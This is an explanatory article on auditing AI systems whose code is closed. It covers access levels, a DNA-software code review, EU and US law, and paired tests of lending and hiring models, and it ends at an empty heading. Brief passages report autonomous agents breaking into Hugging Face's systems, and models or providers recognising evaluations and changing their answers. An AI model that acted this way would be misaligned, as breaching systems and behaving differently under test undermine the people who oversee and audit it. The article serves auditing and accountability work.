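# Auditing an AI model whose source code cannot be inspected

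## What an auditor cannot see when the code is closed

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system against a claim or a standard, for example that a hiring tool rates men and women alike. A company's own staff can carry one out, and so can regulators, researchers, journalists or experts for one side in a lawsuit. Outsiders mostly can't see inside the system. In Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines audits as a way to understand how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system".

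A hypothetical lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. A regulator suspects that the model refuses one group of applicants too often and asks to see how it works, but the lender declines. How much this limits the regulator depends on what the system consists of, and the source code is only one part of it.

### The parts of a deployed system

The code is the instructions that programmers wrote for training and running the model. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code, determine the model's output. The training data are the records of past loans that the training program used to compute the weights. The surrounding system is everything else involved in turning an application into a decision, including the step that converts a form into numbers and fills in a missing income, the threshold above which a score counts as an approval, and the employee who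 can overrule the result. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and answers the auditor's queries, which here is the lender. If the model is a language model, the surrounding system also includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts before every user's message.

In a simple case the whole decision fits on one line. The model computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

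and the lender approves the loan if the score is at least t. The x's are the applicant's details, such as income and debts. The w's and b are the weights, and t is the threshold. The source code contains the formula. It need not contain any of the weights, which come out of training, and t may sit in a settings file that a manager can edit. Two lenders could therefore run identical code and treat the same applicant in opposite ways. An applicant with a score of 0.62 gets a loan when t is 0.60 and no loan when t is 0.65, with the code and the weights unchanged.

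Writing for a legal audience in *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. With machine learning, they wrote, the code shows the learning method but not the rule the system learned from its data. Even with ordinary hand-written programs, they noted, experts often struggle to tell what the code will do by reading it.

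In January 2026, the social network X published the code that picks posts for its "For You" feed. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the release left out the trained model, the training data and the relative importance of likes, replies and other signals, which X withheld "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, could not reproduce the feed because he had the code but not the model it runs. X has since released some of what was missing. In May, X (2026) packaged a small pre-trained version of the ranking model with the code. On August 13, it added the working coefficients and the filters that remove posts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to Antipov, copying a post's link counts forty times as much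 as liking it, which could not have been learned from the January code.

Choices made outside the model can matter just as much. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes an audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families for child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county. The auditors considered the tool's design choices to be policy decisions. They thought one of these choices, the method of grouping risk scores, gave a misleading picture of families and treated them as risky by association.

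The list of parts is longer for large modern systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) provides an inventory for investigators to use after something has gone wrong. It includes the document stores a model consults before it answers, records of an AI agent's actions, and the routing rules that decide which model receives a request. Some of the evidence closest to a decision, such as the exact text the model was processing at that moment, exists only briefly and companies rarely save it, so an auditor who obtained all the code a month later would still not have it.

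### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor can see come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds "outside-the-box" access to documents and data. The table applies the paper's four levels to the lender.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the lender's auditor could do with it |
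|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Submit test applications and compare the approvals |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, most commonly the scores or probabilities behind an output | Tell a near miss (0.59) from a clear refusal (0.10) |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations and gradients (how the output shifts when an input or a weight shifts slightly), and the ability to train the model further | Calculate which details push a score down, and by how much |
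| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Check whether past loans under-represent one group, and read why the lender set the threshold where it did |

Source code falls in the last row. In this scheme, an auditor can have either the code or all of the model's weights without the other. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) instead counts source code as part of white-box access. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs, prompts and document stores of a deployed system with no view into the model, which is nearly the reverse of what Casper and colleagues meant. Readers learn little from an audit report's claim of grey-box access unless the report lists what the auditor received.

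The more recent *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits the scale into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It then combines the first two into three levels, from black-box queries with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information. Time deserves its own entry because evaluators may get little of it. The paper notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

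Most outside auditors have only the access described in the first row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Casper and colleagues argued that such auditors miss failures that deeper access would expose, a difference researchers have since measured. They also noted that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's components one at a time. When the lender's system refuses an application, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model, from an identity check that ran before it, or from an employee who overruled the model.

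### What a code review found in New York

Auditors fight for source code even though it settles so little. The best-documented reason comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed to interpret DNA samples that mix several people's genetic material. For each suspect, the program computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

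For years the lab refused defence lawyers' requests to have the program examined, saying the code was proprietary, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the lab also withheld the runnable program, even from experts under a court's secrecy order, so the defence could not do black-box tests either. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, became the first to order the lab to hand over the code. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm, read it for the defence and found a function that contradicted the method the lab had described in sworn testimony and in scientific journals.

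At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the observed gene variants in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97% in any one of them, the program dropped the locus from the calculation without reporting it. Dropping a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Suppose the ratios at the other loci multiply to 50 and the dropped locus had a ratio of 0.1, which favoured the suspect. The full calculation gives 5, which is "limited" support for the prosecution on the lab's verbal scale. Without the locus, the result is 50, or "moderate" support.

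Matthews and colleagues write that the lab added the function in 2011, after taking the new program offline for repairs. The lab did not report the change to the state commission that had approved the tool. A lab official later swore that no report was necessary because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". The lab went on to use the tool in about 1,350 cases.

Caproni made the code public in October 2017, which let Matthews and colleagues measure what the function did. They ran the lab's own validation samples through the program with the function on and then with it off. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%, but its effect on the final results was much smaller. The team compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in it. Of those 28,000 comparisons, five changed from a correct exclusion to a false inclusion, and four changed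 the other way. For people whose DNA was in the sample, the verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons. The researchers called the number of affected samples modest and found no sign that anyone had intended to harm defendants. The lab has maintained throughout that the tool's calculations were reliable.

Reading the code revealed that the step existed and that the lab's public description was wrong, but only running it could show how much the step mattered. Tests from outside would probably have missed the step, since a missing locus can't be detected from the final ratio and the verbal label changed in only 0.4% of the comparisons with non-contributors. But Adams could find the rule in the code because people wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool by hand. In the lender's system, a reviewer could find a comparable step in the input processing, such as a line that discards income from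 a second job, but could not learn from the code how heavily the model had learned to weigh a postcode.

### Why owners refuse

Commercial secrecy is the familiar reason for keeping code closed. COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Equivant, the company behind it, treats the algorithm as a trade secret, but a Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS scores when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Competition has made AI companies more guarded, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), though some developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Llama and Qwen, release parts of their systems.

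Another objection is that people could misuse the information. Kroll and colleagues point out that tax cheats who knew the rule for selecting returns for audit could stay just outside it. Privacy is a particular difficulty in lending, because explaining a credit decision can mean disclosing the financial records behind it, which the law may forbid. Access can also weaken security. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees a language model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and that one who can retrain the model or study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker. They add that access takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set it up and supervise it.

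Some of these reasons are much stronger against publishing code than against letting an auditor inspect it. An auditor bound to secrecy does not help anyone cheat on taxes, and the New York lab refused access even on those terms. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors add much to the risk of leaks, because AI companies constantly hire researchers from one another and the researchers take their knowledge with them. They also report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right about learned models, for the reasons Kroll and colleagues gave, but it does not justify withholding the weights and the data as well.

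The organisation under audit may also never have had the material, because many firms deploy a model that another company developed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its own logs, prompts and document store but cannot inspect the model. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice. If the lender had bought its approval model from a vendor, it could be willing to share everything it had and still be unable to produce the model's weights. The regulator would then have to deal with the vendor, over which it may have no legal power.

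### What the auditor can still do

Testing is the most direct method. The auditor sends the model chosen inputs, records the outputs and uses statistics to estimate how it handles untested inputs. If the service is open to the public, the auditor does not need the provider's consent, but a provider that notices the tests can block them or answer them differently from real applications.

The auditor can also try to reconstruct the model, either by training an imitation, called a surrogate model, on the hidden model's answers, or by reverse-engineering software that the provider has already given to users. The auditor needs only the answers or a copy of the software to do this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify what an investigator learns from surrogates as low-confidence evidence, partly because there is no settled way to state how uncertain it is.

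An auditor can use cryptographic proofs to check a hidden model only if the provider cooperates, because only someone who holds the weights can produce them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. It then computes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the model is true and reveals nothing else about it. Kroll and colleagues proposed these tools for automated decisions in 2016. Ten years later, Charnock and colleagues still expected that the tools would have to become more efficient on large computations before companies could rely on them at scale.

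## Stating the claim and securing the right to test it

Each of these methods needs a precise claim to test. The regulator's suspicion that the lender refuses one group too often is too vague, because it doesn't specify which applicants count, how often is too often, or how sure the regulator must be before acting. With a precise claim, the auditor also knows what to ask for, though regulators, researchers and rejected applicants have very different legal rights to ask.

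### From a worry to a claim

Suppose the lender's system approves 62% of applicants from group A and 54% of those from group B. The auditor does not know these figures and has to estimate them.

The auditor first defines the population, the cases that the claim covers. It could be every complete application for a personal loan that the lender received between January and June. If the lender's website uses an eligibility quiz to turn some people away before they can apply, this definition leaves them out. The auditor also has to specify whether the claim is about the model alone or the whole system, including its identity check and employees' overrides.

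Next comes the measure. A common choice is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions:

gap = |P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| = |0.62 − 0.54| = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the disparity between groups as the gap in their average predictions. This equals the gap in approval rates if an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the model outputs scores instead, the two gaps can differ, because groups with the same average score may have different shares of members above the approval threshold.

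A gap of 8 points between two groups' approval rates can arise even if the model treats similar people alike. Suppose it approves 72% of higher-income applicants and 42% of lower-income ones, whatever their group. If two-thirds of group A and two-fifths of group B have higher incomes, the model will approve 62% of group A and 54% of group B. An auditor should compare applicants with the same finances to test whether the model treats similar people differently, and use the overall gap to test who ends up with credit.

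The tolerance is the largest gap at which the model still passes, here 5 points. Setting it requires a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable, which statistics can't supply, and a different measure can reverse the result. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rough screen for discriminatory hiring. It flags a process when one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The lender's ratio is 54/62, or 0.87, so it would pass the four-fifths rule but fail a 5-point tolerance. Either side could pick the measure that favours it after seeing the results, which is a good reason to settle on one beforehand. Diakopoulos adds that clear thresholds and a clear scope make it harder for the audited company to dispute what the findings mean.

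The last choice is the error rate. The auditor sees only a sample, so the measured gap will differ from the true one by chance. The auditor may fail a lender whose true gap is within 5 points, or pass one whose gap is larger. A common convention caps the chance of the first mistake at 5%. The claim also needs a limit on the second, such as a 20% chance of missing a true gap of 8 points. Together with the tolerance, these limits determine how many test applications the auditor needs.

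Someone must also decide whether the regulator has to prove a breach or the lender has to prove compliance. If an audit measures a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of 6, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. If the permitted gap falls within that range, the audit proves neither. Small audits have wide margins of error, so they tend to favour the side without the burden of proof.

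The finished claim might read: "Among complete personal-loan applications from January to June, the deployed system's approval rates for groups A and B differ by at most 5 percentage points. The auditor will report a breach only on evidence that would arise less than 5% of the time if the difference were within that limit." The auditor can test this claim without source code. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and more computing power improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access to the model did. For this claim, the auditor should probably negotiate for more test applications first.

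### What European law lets an auditor demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, makes the lender's financial supervisor the authority in charge. The supervisor can have full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as its tasks require. It can have the source code only after a reasoned request that meets two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

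A supervisor who wants the code needs a record of the tests already run and the question they left open. This restriction hinders an auditor less than it might seem to, because the code of a learned model does not contain its weights. Article 74 of the AI Act does not mention weights, but it builds on the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance, which lets authorities demand technical information, acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act allows authorities to use the sampling power remotely. That could arguably support test applications from invented customers, though the drafters of the 2019 rules had physical products in mind.

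The supervisor can't yet use these powers to enforce the high-risk rules against the lender. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for credit assessment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the delay applies to the chapter on obligations for high-risk systems. Article 74 is in another chapter, but it ties source-code access to those obligations, which don't apply to the lender before December 2027. Even then, a transitional rule exempts most private systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. Meanwhile, data-protection authorities can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to demand the information they need.

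The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. If the groups are ethnic or religious, the lender may not be free to record membership. The amending law, whose text is on EUR-Lex, adds an Article 4a that lets providers of high-risk systems process this sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and no other party may receive or access the sensitive records. An outside auditor would need another legal basis to obtain the group labels, or would have to let the lender calculate the gap and then find a way to check the calculation.

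General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are covered by a different power. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate these models either to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may fine a provider that refuses.

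In July 2026 the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It can ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, so that the provider has more difficulty recognising the test and adjusting the answers. Outside experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols. To judge their independence, the Commission looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These rules go much further than Article 74, but they would not cover the lender's approval model. If the lender had built its system on a general-purpose language model, the AI Office could examine that model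 and still learn little about the lender's threshold.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The platform chooses the auditor, but it cannot choose one that sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommendation algorithm works and how the company tested it. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The platform may ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Other qualifying researchers have a right to public data. In December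 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves.

A rejected applicant has a separate right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might suffice. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation in that case. National law may not give trade secrets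 automatic priority. Such explanations could help an auditor choose what to test, but each describes only one decision, so they would not reveal the 8-point gap.

### Testing without permission in the United States

American researchers who test public websites without consent have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to check hiring sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms of service forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act's access rule. He dismissed the case because the researchers' plan was not a crime, which left them nothing to sue over.

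A district court's ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it left open whether a contract or policy can define the limits of authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites in breach of their terms.

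Private lawsuits remain possible. The data company hiQ won an appeal ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the computer-crime law. LinkedIn then won on breach of contract, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment in 2022. Auditing a lender carries a further risk, because a false statement meant to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision can itself be a crime. An outsider who copied Wilson and Mislove's method with invented borrowers would take a greater risk than they did. Testing in an environment that the lender has agreed to provide would be safer.

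Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for one to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who found that the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. Researchers who bypass a technical lock are left with narrower exemptions, such as the existing one for security research, but the refusal does not make ordinary queries unlawful.

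New York City goes further and requires an audit. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, the same calculation that produced the lender's 0.87, and can do this from past decisions without seeing any code. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a very low ratio can still comply.

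Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 published audits among 391 employers and could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group.

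Federal policy on the most advanced models relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring by the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The external auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls work, which is a different claim from one about how a model treats people.

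Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. The gap is real, although she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow question and publish a favourable answer. Goyal and colleagues describe how limited an outside investigation can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved.

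### Contracts, trade secrets and trade agreements

An auditor who has no legal power to demand access usually has to accept the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have long forbidden customers to reverse-engineer its models or use their output to develop competing ones. Reverse engineering means working out how a product is built by studying it. An auditor who trains a surrogate model on a service's answers may breach both kinds of clause, even if the surrogate is used only for measurement.

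Trade-secret law does not by itself forbid this kind of study. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering as a proper way to discover a secret, and the EU's directive of the same year allows people to study or take apart a product they have lawfully acquired. But a contract can remove much of that freedom. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering.

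European law protects users of software a little better. The Software Directive lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a program observe and test it to work out the ideas behind it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. Decompiling, which turns the finished program back into something close to source code, is lawful only for limited purposes, such as making another program work with it. The right to observe helps an auditor who has an app on a phone, but is much less certain to help one who sends queries to a remote server and never receives a copy. It is also unsettled whether a file of learned weights is a computer program.

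Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from demanding the source code of another member's software, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using the software there. The rule has an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure. The exception would probably cover a regulator investigating one foreign lender, but a law requiring every foreign lender to deposit its code before opening for business would be harder to defend. Academics and journalists are not covered by the exception. In 2023 the United States stopped backing similar clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate.

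Companies pushed for these clauses after some governments demanded source code as a condition of entering their markets, and their fear of copying is reasonable. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can help someone reproduce a model, extract its training data or find ways past its safeguards. A rival who trained a good imitation from a few thousand answers would get at little cost what the lender had learned from years of bad loans. Owners also have a legal reason to be strict, because information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. These arguments justify confidentiality agreements, limits on copying and supervised access. They are weaker grounds for forbidding a researcher to publish approval rates, which reveal very little about how to rebuild the model.

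### Proposals for a safe harbour

Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, a promise that those who follow agreed rules will not be punished for testing. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To support this second promise, either an independent body would approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal suspensions through a fair process.

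The second promise matters because a company can stop a study without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising. A lawsuit would have taken months and given the researchers a chance to defend themselves.

Companies object that an attacker and a researcher may send the same queries, and that anyone can claim good faith after getting caught. Approving researchers in advance answers part of this objection, but a company that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics, so Longpre and colleagues wanted outsiders involved. Rules of conduct also help, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous flaws privately and leave other people's data alone. Even a well-designed promise binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors and third parties could still act against a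 researcher. It also protects only people who can already reach a model, such as users of a public chatbot, so the lender could sign one and still refuse to run test applications.

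## Designing the inputs for a black-box test

An auditor with permission to send test applications can invent applicants, alter real cases, watch a live service from outside, or collect records from people whose applications the model has processed. The choice limits what the audit can prove. For example, testing with invented applicants can show that a postcode changes the lender's decision, but not how many real people were refused a loan because of it.

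### A paired test of the lender

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice with one attribute changed. Any difference between the two decisions comes from that change or from chance. Economists used the method on employers long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than identical ones with distinctively Black names.

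Suppose the lender provides a test environment. The auditor writes 1,000 applications and submits each in two versions, one with a name and postcode typical of group A and one with a name and postcode typical of group B. Income, debts and everything else stay the same.

| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A version approved** | 550 | 40 |
| **A version refused** | 20 | 390 |

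The lender approves 59% of the A versions and 57% of the B versions. The 940 pairs with matching decisions add nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the other 60: (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, measures whether those 60 split more unevenly than chance would explain:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0

If the change made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can conclude that the name and postcode affect the decision. Without pairing, the auditor would probably have missed this, because a comparison of 1,000 A applicants with 1,000 unrelated B applicants has a margin of error of about 4 points, twice the gap.

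This result doesn't settle the claim about the 5-point tolerance, because that claim is about the approval rates of real applicants, and differences in income affect those rates.

The auditor also has to choose the base applications carefully, because a black box returns only approvals and refusals. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.60 and the B version lowers every score by 0.03. An applicant who scored 0.62 drops to 0.59 and loses the loan, while one who scored 0.80 drops to 0.77 and still gets it. An auditor who tested only strong applicants would therefore miss the effect. Testing only borderline applicants would expose it but exaggerate how often it changes the decision, since most real applicants are not borderline.

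Paired tests are easy to run once the applications exist, and most of the work is making those applications believable. An invented person has no credit history, so outside a test environment the lender's identity check might reject both versions before either reached the model.

### What else a name or postcode changes

The lender's model may never receive the applicant's name, in which case changing the name can affect only other parts of the system, such as the identity check or an employee who reviews the file. The postcode is more likely to reach the model, but changing it also changes the local house prices and default rates. If the B postcode has more defaults, the auditor can't tell from the 2-point gap whether the model responded to that risk or to something else about the area. To separate the effects of name and postcode, the auditor can add two versions, one with only the name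 changed and one with only the postcode changed. The auditor can also choose postcodes that have similar prices and default rates but different proportions of the two groups.

Names have the same problem, because they also suggest education, income and citizenship. Auditors usually use long lists of names so that no single name determines the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from lists based on US voter and mortgage records. It treats the labels as what a name suggests, not as anyone's true group.

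An auditor can easily misattribute a gap when the inputs differ in more than one way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five language models estimate a salary for every version. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers then varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The wording used for men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

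A model can also miss the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind 504 of the résumés. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. When a paired test finds no gap, the model may treat the groups alike or may have missed the signal.

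With real applications, the auditor usually has names and postcodes but no group labels, and must infer them. A common method combines the two clues. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, as do 80% of residents of the applicant's postcode and half of the whole population. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.5 / 0.5) = 6 to 1, or about 86%.

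The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Wrong labels distort the gap. If the groups are equally large and the method mislabels a random 10% of each, the lender's 8-point gap will look like 6.4 points. But the mistakes may not be random. Members of B who live in mostly-A areas may be richer than the rest of their group, and if the method counts them as A, the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

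### Language models as recruiters

In the biggest recent paired test of hiring, Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in first and last name. They matched the applicants to about 6,000 real US job postings and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

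GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing 14 models.

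Gao and colleagues used the same prompt and the same yes-or-no question throughout. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied the question. In hiring, medical triage and consumer lending, five models rated applications from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, and ranked them four at a time. Only the names revealed race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was comparable to or larger than any effect of race or gender.

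The two studies used mostly different models and materials, and either difference could explain why one found small gaps and the other found none. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles in each field. They also took two precautions that would suit an audit of the lender.

The first check was to plant gaps of known size in the rankings and see whether the analysis found them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, so the study can't rule out gaps that small. The lender's auditor could likewise change some of the B versions' approvals to refusals in a copy of the results and see whether the analysis detects the gap.

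The researchers also disguised the test by mixing strong and weak candidates and rotating the names evenly among them. Without the disguise, the models ranked four identical applications under different names. They declared a tie every time, and 89% of their answers about the purpose of the request described it as a fairness or bias test. Results from such a test are weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. With the disguise, the share of answers that mentioned a fairness test fell to 2%.

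### Altering real cases and checking known relations

Invented applicants can have combinations of details that never occur in real life. An auditor can instead take a real application and change one field at a time, which shows which changes would have reversed that decision. This requires real records, and therefore the applicants' consent or a legal right to the data.

Changes can still produce an impossible person, such as a 45-year-old whose work history fits a 22-year-old. Changing one field at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two fields change together. A form with 20 fields has 190 pairs, and few auditors will try them all. Real documents also contain clues to identity that are hard to remove. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which the text of résumés revealed applicants' identity to nine language models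 even after the researchers removed identifying details. A new name on such a résumé may contradict the rest of it.

The auditor can get more from each query by using one answer to choose the next. Suppose the lender approves an applicant who earns €30,000 and refuses the same applicant at €20,000. The auditor tries €25,000, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Ten such queries narrow the cut-off to within €10. If the cut-off is €24,000 in one postcode and €25,500 in another, this applicant needs €1,500 more income in the second. A single refusal would not show the size of that difference. This method relies on higher income never turning an approval into a refusal.

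That assumption can be tested too. A metamorphic test checks whether a known change in the input changes the output as it should. The auditor need not know whether any individual decision is correct, which is a great advantage in lending, where nobody knows in advance who will repay. For the lender, suitable tests include these:

- If the applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, an approval must not become a refusal.
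- If the form gives the same income per month instead of per year, the decision must stay the same.
- If the applicant's hobby changes from chess to football, the decision must stay the same.

Vohra and Ravikiran's finding about list position amounts to a failed metamorphic test, because the order of candidates should not affect their rank. These tests take little effort, since the auditor can generate thousands of variants automatically. But the rules they check can be wrong. For example, a sudden jump in income could reasonably trigger a fraud check, so the auditor has to agree the rules with people who know the business. Passing also proves little by itself, since a lender that refused everyone would pass all three tests.

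### Watching a live platform

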